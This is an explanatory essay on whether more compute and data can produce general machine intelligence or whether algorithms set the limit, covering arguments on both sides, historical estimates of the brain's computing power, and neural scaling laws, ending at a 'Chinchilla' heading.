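# Whether more compute and data are enough for machine intelligence, or algorithms set the limit

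## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about what produces it. One side holds that a general learning method produces more intelligent systems when given more computation and data, and that present methods are general enough or nearly so. The other side holds that computation and data only add to what a system knows and can do, and that its algorithm determines whether it can be intelligent at all. By intelligence, both sides usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability of a system to acquire and use skills in any field, as a person can.

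Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Scaling means increasing compute, data and model size while the method stays essentially the same. The algorithm is the method, as distinct from its inputs, and consists of the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the training procedure and the way the trained model runs.

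### How a language model works

Most of the argument now concerns the language model, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the list for the latest token reflects all the text before it.

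Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage from a large body of text, and the training program then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The loss is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and one in two gives 0.69. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 4 and 2 in these cases. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute.

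Developers then train the model further on worked examples and by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that these later stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. After these stages, developers usually freeze the parameters.

To run the model, software picks one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. The compute used this way is called inference compute. Because each pass takes the text so far as input, the model can produce intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them in its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before it answers.

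### The argument against scaling

None of the authors below states the whole argument in one place. The following version is a reconstruction from several of them.

1. Compute and data grow exponentially; a common version has them doubling about every year.
2. That growth enlarges a system's skills and knowledge.
3. Intelligence also requires a system to represent itself, so that it can notice its own errors and repair them.
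4. The algorithm fixes whether a system can do this.
5. Growth in compute and data alone therefore does not yield intelligence.

The representation at issue is a self-model, meaning a system's internal representation of its own knowledge, states or behaviour, which it can use to predict or correct itself.

The exact growth rate of compute matters little to the dispute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year, well above the usual figure, but critics of scaling can accept the higher figure without changing the rest of their argument.

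Several recent texts defend the claim that scaling adds only skills. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". A forum post from November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little, and denies that a large stock of slowly learned skills amounts to it. The post relied partly on the observation that no language model had yet produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That support is now much weaker. Genewein and colleagues list a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. The claim can survive these results because a critic can always classify a new feat as a skill,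 but that is also a weakness unless the critic names beforehand a feat that would count against the claim.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that scale gives language models "coverage and interpolation" but does not change the underlying computation. They say people monitor their own uncertainty and can decline to judge, while language models cannot monitor theirs because their architecture includes no mechanism for it. In their view, a model that writes that it is unsure is only producing a likely continuation of the text, with no internal signal of doubt behind it.

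They rely mainly on describing text generation as a random walk. The software samples each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, and nothing in the sampling refers to truth. This description is accurate but covers only the output, and much the same description would fit a person typing one word at a time. The dispute is about what happens inside the function that computes the probabilities. Whether a trained model carries usable signals about its own reliability has to be tested by experiment.

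Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) link self-representation to the algorithm more bluntly in *BriLLM-MetaPred*. They start from a mathematical theory under which an intelligent system must be able to reason about its own reasoning without limit. If the theory is right, they write, general intelligence "cannot emerge from scale", because enlarging a model changes its settings without adding the mechanism for such reasoning. They also built a small model with such a mechanism. The model keeps a single internal state, compares the result of one step from that state with the result of a longer simulation, and trains on the difference, which requires no outside labels.

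The model is tiny by present standards, with about 13 million parameters. It reached perplexities of 229 and 249 in two runs, while a conventional model of the same size reached 279 both times, though the group did not match the two for the amount of computation used. A separate set of runs is more informative. Removing the self-consistency signal changed perplexity from 36.70 to 36.68, much less than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues answer that the mechanism matters mostly for adaptation while the model is running, which was switched off in this test. Yet when they switched adaptation on in one partly trained model, its loss went only from 8.5122 to 8.5121. These results give no sign that the component, which is indispensable according to the theory, helps a model predict, and the models are far too small to test general intelligence either way.

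*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to reach a similar conclusion. It lists twenty-three properties that any general intelligence would need and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others. The list includes a self-model and continuous internal error correction, but only as candidates, and the paper analyses six other properties in detail. Bakshi denies that either scaling or any single advance in architecture could produce AGI, so the thesis supports the algorithmic side less than it seems to.

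Bakshi rests this on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that psychology and economics do not reduce to physics, because many different physical arrangements can realise the same psychological state and so no law in the vocabulary of physics captures it. Fodor's argument is about explanation, and a physical process can still produce things that physics has no word for. If many arrangements can realise a self-model, a trained network might be one of them. Bakshi also makes testable predictions. One is that gains in symbol grounding (the connection between words and the things they name) will not bring gains in causal reasoning. A strong correlation between the two across families of models would count against this prediction.

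In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) attributes the limits of machine intelligence to architecture. Engineers use the transformer for text, images and sound, whereas areas of the brain's cortex differ in structure according to their function. Seol likens the transformer to the hippocampus, which binds events into remembered sequences, and proposes a system of modules with different structures, which designers fix before training. The paper's clearest engineering example is the convolutional network, an older image-recognition design with some of the structure of vision built in, which reached strong results on a fraction of the data that later designs required. The built-in structure reduced the data needed, but the later designs also reached strong results by learning that structure, as an advocate of scaling would have predicted.

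### The argument for scaling

The opposing case fits the same form.

1. A learner under pressure to predict well keeps whatever internal representations lower its loss.
2. Self-models are among the representations that help. A system that writes out long solutions, for instance, does better if it can tell which of its steps are shaky.
3. Present architectures can express such representations, and training finds more of them as compute and data increase.
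4. Compute and data go on increasing.
5. Scaling therefore yields intelligence, self-models included.

This is also a reconstruction, especially the step about self-models. Its core comes from the essay *Scaling hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale that was out of reach when the essay appeared. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* opposes the idea but fairly states its strong version, that the structure of general intelligence is latent in the statistical regularities of a large and varied enough dataset, and that a large enough model will extract it. Some researchers thought the matter was settled. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later cited that line as the mistake of the period.

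Theory gives some support to the argument for scale. Genewein and colleagues start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but pretraining on text from the whole internet looks like a limited approximation of its universal prediction, and the approximation improves with scale. They infer that the present approach might achieve a lot if models are expressive enough and training methods powerful enough, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Both conditions concern the algorithm, so the inference assumes part of what the critics deny. The original AIXI also cannot represent itself, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Later work extends the theory to agents that can represent themselves, but the original version gives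 no reason to expect a self-model.

Both sides accept that some algorithms cannot produce intelligence with any amount of compute. A commenter on the post *the local unit of intelligence is flops* gave the extreme example of a hashmap, a table that stores entries and looks them up. The sides disagree about whether large trained networks face a representational limit, something that a system cannot express, or does not learn to express, however much data it gets. Mathematics can sometimes settle what an architecture cannot express, but finding out what trained models fail to learn requires studying the models themselves. Liu and colleagues allow that scaling might produce general intelligence if training happened to build the required mechanisms, though they would consider that lucky. Advocates of scaling think that the pressure to predict makes training likely to build those mechanisms.

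### Three claims about scaling

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three claims: that scaling is sufficient for AGI, that it is necessary, and that scale is the binding constraint on progress now. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs achieves little.

Compute can be the binding constraint even when scaling is not sufficient. Suppose a laboratory has found a better training method and tried it on small models, but has no chips free to run it at full size. Chips would not have been enough without the method, but the laboratory now has the method, and a shortage of chips is what limits it this year.

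Several critics of scaling deny only that it is sufficient. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but not sufficient, partly because newly gathered data eventually stops adding variety. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that "pure scaling" had failed but allowed that scaling might be part of the solution. Both positions are compatible with compute being the field's tightest constraint. Liu and colleagues also deny that scale is necessary, since on their theory a working AGI need not be a large model. On the other side, a company that gets better models each time it buys more chips has evidence that compute is the tightest constraint, but much weaker evidence that more chips will be enough.

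The supply of data, rather than compute or algorithms, may set the limit. In *will scaling work*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic estimates that the available data falls short by a factor of 100,000. The believer rightly treats this as a separate objection, because running out of data would stop scaling but leave open whether it would have worked.

The two objections overlap when skills are missing from the data. Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, separates shortages of quantity (more of the same), of quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and of coverage (skills missing from the dataset, such as operating machines in a factory). Coverage matters most to a system that learns only what its data contains. In an earlier article, the newsletter AI Snake Oil leaned towards the view that language models learn this way,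 and inferred that more data stops helping once the data includes every task it ever will. A learner that extrapolated better would need less coverage, so a shortage of coverage depends partly on the algorithm.

### Why the answer changes the forecasts

Forecasters can extrapolate from past growth in compute. They often use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculation, the same chips count for three times as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If compute is the limit, forecasters can use the growth rate to calculate a date. A goal that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is three years away at tenfold annual growth and five years away at fourfold. The hard part is estimating how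 much compute the goal needs. One way to guess is to use a biological anchor, a quantity from biology, such as the brain's computing rate, that serves as a proxy for the compute human-level AI would need.

If a missing idea sets the limit, there is no measured quantity to base a calculation on. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes beyond AGI and think scaling is the only one for which a forecasting model can be fitted to past data. They call predicting true paradigm shifts nearly impossible. Scaling is therefore convenient to forecast with, but this isn't evidence that scaling is what matters.

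Algorithmic progress can be partly forecast, though. Small improvements have accumulated steadily enough for effective compute to include them as a separate growth rate. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, left unchanged, falls short of human-level AGI. They class much of what it lacks, such as learning after deployment and far longer working memory, as extensions that large research communities are already pursuing. Forecasters who agree that the missing pieces are extensions can still extrapolate, with wider error bars, unlike those who think a new kind of algorithm is needed.

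The second view alone does not justify a confident late date either, because nobody can predict when someone will have the needed idea. It might happen next year or take a century. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, but it relies on separate arguments about electricity and scarce data to reach that figure.

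## Comparing computers with brains, from the 1970s on

The brain is the one system known to produce general intelligence, so early forecasters tried to work out how much computing it does and when machines would match it. Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, made one of the first detailed attempts in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change state 1,000 times a second. That comes to 40 trillion bits per second, which he took to be about a million times the power of the PDP-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories at the time. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold within ten years, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy as much raw computing power as a human brain has.

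Neurons fire far less often than a thousand times a second, so the figure was too high in that respect. But Moravec left out synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and most later authors count signals there. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviews about thirty estimates. The lowest is about 10¹¹ bits per second and the highest is 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

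### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec's later method, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), scales up from the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already know how to do. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points of the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected machines of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with such computers to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

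The weak step in Moravec's estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. He scaled by volume, but his own figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons gives 10¹² instructions per second, a hundred times less than his estimate. As a check, he used the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so an estimate ten times higher would fit the result equally well if the efficiency were one three-hundredth.

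Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, applied the same reasoning to other brain regions. He based one estimate on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation took about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying by 100 billion neurons gives 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. He got 10¹⁴ from software that located sounds as the auditory system does. He allowed up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to preserve an individual's personality. He predicted human-level AI by 2029.

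Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a graphics chip capable of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost around $10,000. But the hardware alone did not produce a humanlike robot.

### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which signals reach them, then by the amount of calculation assumed for each signal. The table shows five versions cited in Carlsmith's review. They come from the physicist Max Tegmark, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil, and the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle.

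| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Calculation per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | about 10¹² |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 operation | 10¹⁵ |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 operation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits, counted as 5 operations | about 10¹⁷ |

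Bostrom used his figure to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. The five authors use the same method and differ mainly in their inputs, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is sound.

The higher firing rates are almost certainly wrong. Each spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends) uses energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if every neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, at least a hundred times lower than Bostrom's rate.

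### Simulating the brain at different levels of detail

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave like it. The estimate depends on how detailed the copy has to be. A model that averages over groups of neurons needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one that follows individual spikes needs about 10¹⁸. Including the cells' chemistry raises the figure to 10²⁵, and tracking the random behaviour of single molecules raises it to 10⁴³. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a million-dollar supercomputer could reach the spiking level in 2019, the chemical level in 2044 and the molecular level in 2111.

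In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants thought the necessary detail lay between spikes and chemistry, a range across which the compute required varies by a factor of ten million. The individual estimates are also uncertain. Carlsmith points out that the figure for the spiking model is inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the chart, which would give 10¹⁹.

Published estimates differ in large part because some are for copying the brain's physical processes and others are for doing what the brain does. Copying the processes can take vastly more calculation, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more than adding two numbers.

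### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how much compute would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. His main method counts the signals arriving at synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The simplest model needs one FLOP per signal, to add to the receiving neuron's voltage. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per signal to cover more complicated behaviour at the synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He adds similar amounts for determining when neurons fire and for learning, but the total stays in the same range because he rounds to powers of ten.

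The second method is Moravec's, which scales up from the retina or the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives it less weight because nobody knows how far those regions resemble the rest of the brain. The third uses physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg calculated from this that the brain can perform at most 1.6 × 10²² information-erasing operations per second. The principle does not limit operations that erase nothing, so Carlsmith doesn't think the method is conclusive, though he doubts that the brain exceeds the bound. The fourth method compares how much information moves between neurons with how much moves inside computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not vet that estimate.

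He concludes that, more likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than ten per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He gives no date for human-level AI, because software of that quality may be very hard to create.

He estimates a sufficient amount, and compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough for a new bridge, but not whether a better design would need half as many.

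### Whether the estimates are too high or too low

The first argument that estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain are too high is that neurons are redundant. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, so many neurons may be carrying the same few quantities. Averaging over many neurons reduces the effect of noise in single neurons, but a digital computer doesn't need to do this. Carlsmith says that with more time, he would have looked into redundancy first.

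He also applies the counting method to the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about a billion clock cycles a second. An investigator who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high, and counting parts in a brain could overestimate its computation in the same way.

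These estimates may be too low because they assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models allow. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce one detailed neuron model, and Carlsmith estimates that running the network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If all 100 billion neurons needed that much, the total would be 10²¹ FLOP/s, though a different network may be able to reproduce the neuron model with less computation.

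Neuroscience cannot currently settle whether more compute and data are enough or algorithms set the limit. Researchers have had a wiring diagram for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods did not reveal how the chip organises its processing.

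Whether Carlsmith's estimate is too high or too low matters to the dispute about scaling. If the brain needs less compute than Carlsmith thinks, today's models already use far more than a person does, and something other than compute must explain why they fall short. If the brain needs much more, a lack of compute could still be the reason.

### The compute of a lifetime

Multiplying the brain's computing rate by a person's age gives a rough total for the computation behind everything that person has learned. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the brain's total. They put the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five hundred times the brain's total.

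GPT-4 should have had more than enough compute to become generally intelligent if a general learning method needed only as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime. It passed professional examinations, but it could not learn a job over several months as a new employee does. That counts against the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which any reasonable method reaches human level at about human compute. Most advocates of scaling make a weaker claim, that present methods will reach human level with more compute, and the comparison is not evidence against that.

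The result also depends on the estimate of brain compute. Training Grok 4 took as much compute as thirty years at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a rate a little above the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If the brain runs at the bottom of that range, the same compute would cover 50,000 thirty-year lifetimes. If it runs at 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than it needs, one lifetime would take 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. So models have probably used more compute than a person, but by an unknown margin.

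### Words heard and tokens read

We can compare how much data people and computers learn from without a theory of how neurons work. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of fourteen. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three words for every four tokens, that is about 100,000 times as many words as the child heard.

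The word count leaves out what children see, hear and touch. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec puts the raw input to human eyes and ears at megabytes per second. At just one megabyte per second, sixteen waking hours a day for thirty years come to about 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of text are about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure the person has received about ten times as much data as the model. Most of that input is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason, so images cannot account for much of the difference.

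One explanation is that the brain has a better learning algorithm, one that gets more out of each example. It might do so by using more computation on each one. Over thirty years the same person hears some 200 million words, and the brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of them. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 15 trillion tokens uses about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, less than a hundredth as much. The brain does much else besides processing language, but the difference is large enough that it could still be processing each sentence far more thoroughly. A learner that did this would need both a different algorithm and a lot of compute.

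Another explanation is that evolution did much of the learning beforehand and stored it in the genome. A newborn starts with drives, senses and a brain already divided into regions, whereas a model starts from random numbers. By Moravec's figures, an insect genome's few hundred million bits are enough to specify the connections of its 100,000 or so neurons, but a human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. That is too few to list the brain's connections, let alone store facts about the world. The genome could hold a general plan, some biases about what to attend to, and rules for changing synapses. Most of these are parts of a learning algorithm in the broad sense, so this explanation partly overlaps with the first. The two differ over how much compute it takes to find the algorithm, which Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast tried to estimate from the compute evolution had used.

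A wrong estimate of the brain's compute could explain why training a model seems to take as much calculation as a brain does in many lifetimes, but not why it takes so many words of text.

The comparison may also be unfair, because a model's abilities differ from a person's. A large language model writes passably in dozens of languages and answers questions in law, medicine and programming, which no individual could do however much they studied. Some of the extra text goes toward this breadth. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned only Go. According to Carlsmith, it trained on 4.9 million games against itself. That is about 45 times the 110,000 games someone would finish by playing ten a day for thirty years. Some of the extra games went toward making it stronger than any human player. Even so, the gap is much smaller than the one in language, which suggests that breadth explains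 part of the language gap and that a difference in learning efficiency remains.

Of these explanations for the data gap, the best fit is that the brain has a better algorithm, including whatever evolution built into it. This supports one point made by critics of scaling, that people learn in some way that present models do not. But models may not need to learn that way, just as aircraft fly faster than birds despite using far more energy.

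### Ranking machines against animals

If compute sets the level of intelligence, machines should pass animals in order of brain size before matching people. Moravec drew up such a ranking in 1976. In it, about a thousand neurons are enough for a slug, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion for vision with images, and a hundred billion for near-human behaviour. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots with simpler invertebrates and expected reptile-like machines after a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade. By 1998, he rated the computer of Navlab, an experimental self-driving van, as equal to a housefly.

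Those ratings compare hardware. Navlab's 100 million instructions per second matched Moravec's figure for a fly's nervous system, yet the van could follow roads but do little of what a fly does. Moravec rated the fly by the smallest computer he thought could imitate it, so its rating depends on his assumed conversion between neurons and instructions.

A ranking posted on internet forums in 2022 instead compared the total compute used to train AI systems with the total compute of an animal's brain over its lifetime. It placed AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier (5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP), slightly above a honeybee (10¹⁷), and a Minecraft-playing system from OpenAI (5 × 10²²) above a raven (2 × 10²²) and a cat (2 × 10²¹). Readers objected that the Minecraft system had learned largely by imitating recordings of human players, and that a cat copes with a much more varied world. Neither side had a test that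 both a cat and a program could take, so the order was mostly a matter of opinion.

Comparisons among animals give better but mixed evidence. Octopuses, crows and apes all solve problems, though their brains are laid out very differently. Moravec mentions an octopus that uncorked a bowl to reach a lobster, and notes that in birds, brain regions that mammals lack perform tasks that the cortex performs in mammals. He infers that intelligence may not be so hard to build, since it evolved more than once. The differences between these brains count against the idea that intelligence depends on one special architecture.

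Brain size does not correctly rank species by intelligence either. Elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people. Defenders of scale reply that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more than brain size, and elephants have only about a third as many of those neurons as humans. But the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about twice as many as humans. The number of neurons alone therefore cannot explain why people built civilisations and pilot whales did not. Hands, speech and a long childhood may explain it, as may a difference in how the two brains learn.

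### Speed and the right program

Carlsmith says the basic objection to hardware forecasts is that a machine also needs software to do what the brain does. For this objection he cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among others. Russell points out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a faster computer doesn't improve a bad algorithm and only gets to the wrong answer sooner.

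John McCarthy (1976), one of the founders of AI research, replied to Moravec's first essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". McCarthy suggested testing the claim. By Moravec's own figures, a newer PDP-10 could fully process a picture of a million points in 32,000 seconds, about nine hours, so if speed were all that was missing, a laboratory could run the program overnight and show that it worked.

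Moravec's essay contains the best reply to this. He argued that more power would let researchers try competing schemes that were too slow to run, and that the results would suggest better ones. He compared AI to early aviation, where designers refined their understanding of lift once they had engines strong enough to get clumsy aeroplanes off the ground. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

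Moravec later argued that researchers had been short of such experiments for decades. He writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper machines as computing got cheaper. He illustrates what changed afterwards with software that reads printed text. When computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, programmers designed the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

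Machine learning strengthens the reply, because training is a search for a program. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. But people still have to supply the learning method, so Russell's objection now applies to that method, since a faster computer running a bad learning method still learns badly.

Researchers in the 1980s already had the method for training neural networks that AlexNet relied on, but a typical AI machine of that decade, running at a million operations per second, would have taken about 16,000 years to train it. When a small network performed poorly then, researchers could not tell whether the method was wrong or the computer was too slow.

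## Scaling laws and the growth of compute and data, from 2019 on

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to treat the speed of their computers as fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what they know about the subject. According to Sutton, this helps at first, but progress then stalls and a method that can use more computation overtakes it.

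Many chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov with deep search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

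In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues for two kinds of method that scale with compute, search and learning, each of which covers many algorithms. People often cite the essay as a case for making current models bigger, but he does not argue for keeping any one method. In all four of his examples, a new method replaced an old one. He objects to building in knowledge, such as how space or objects work, and wants researchers to build in methods that can discover it. A critic who thinks the transformer is the wrong architecture can accept the whole essay, as long as the transformer's replacement also improves with more compute.

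Sutton's history also oversimplifies the role of computation. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search with more compute fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for example with learned estimates of how good a position is. Sutton also lists only successes, leaving out the general methods that researchers scaled up without result.

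The writer Gwern Branwen went further in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that simple, existing learning methods become intelligent at sufficient scale. His main evidence was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor but had much the same design. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate or unscramble anagrams without further training, although nobody had designed it to learn this way. Branwen had expected the gains from size to fade at about 100 billion parameters, but they continued in GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

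He also suggested why scale might change what a model represents. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so memorising is easier on a small dataset. Text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so training eventually favours the procedure. This was a conjecture when he wrote it, but it answers the critics more specifically than the observation that bigger models do better.

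### The law of 2020

Branwen relied on measurements from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. With C for compute, N for parameters and D for tokens, and when nothing else is in short supply, the loss is proportional to:

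- C^−0.050, if developers divide the compute between size and data in the best way
- N^−0.076
- D^−0.095

Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues from these small exponents that the returns to compute are poor. But the returns were equally poor while language models were improving fastest. Branwen notes in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that diminishing returns are news only if results are worse than the known curve predicts. The curve held for GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to fit the curve.

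The group also varied the models' shape and found that a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This result concerns only the proportions of one architecture, so it doesn't show that architecture in general hardly matters. The same paper compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary. LSTMs stopped benefiting from earlier text after about a hundred tokens, while transformers kept improving across the whole passage. The older design gained less from the same input, as those who think algorithms set the limit would expect.

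Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute by counting six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with OpenAI's own figure.

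They advised developers to use most new compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Loss falls faster with data than with parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the advice by the finding that larger models learn more from each token, so a large model that stops training early can beat a small one that trains for longer. Developers followed the advice for two years. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

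### Chinchilla

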